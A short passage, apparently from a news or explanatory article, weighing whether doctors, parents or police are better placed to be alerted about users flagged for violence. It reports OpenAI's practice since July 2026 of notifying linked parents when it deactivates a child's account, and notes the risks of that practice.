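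A doctor or a parent is sometimes a better person to tell than the police. A doctor can treat an illness, which a criminal charge would not do, but OpenAI uses mental health experts to help assess difficult cases, not to treat the users concerned. A parent can talk to a teenager the same evening or lock up a gun without a warrant. Constantin reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates their child's account over violence, but only if they have linked their account to the child's. The company is working on a similar alert for pauses. Alerting a violent or frightened parent could make things worse.
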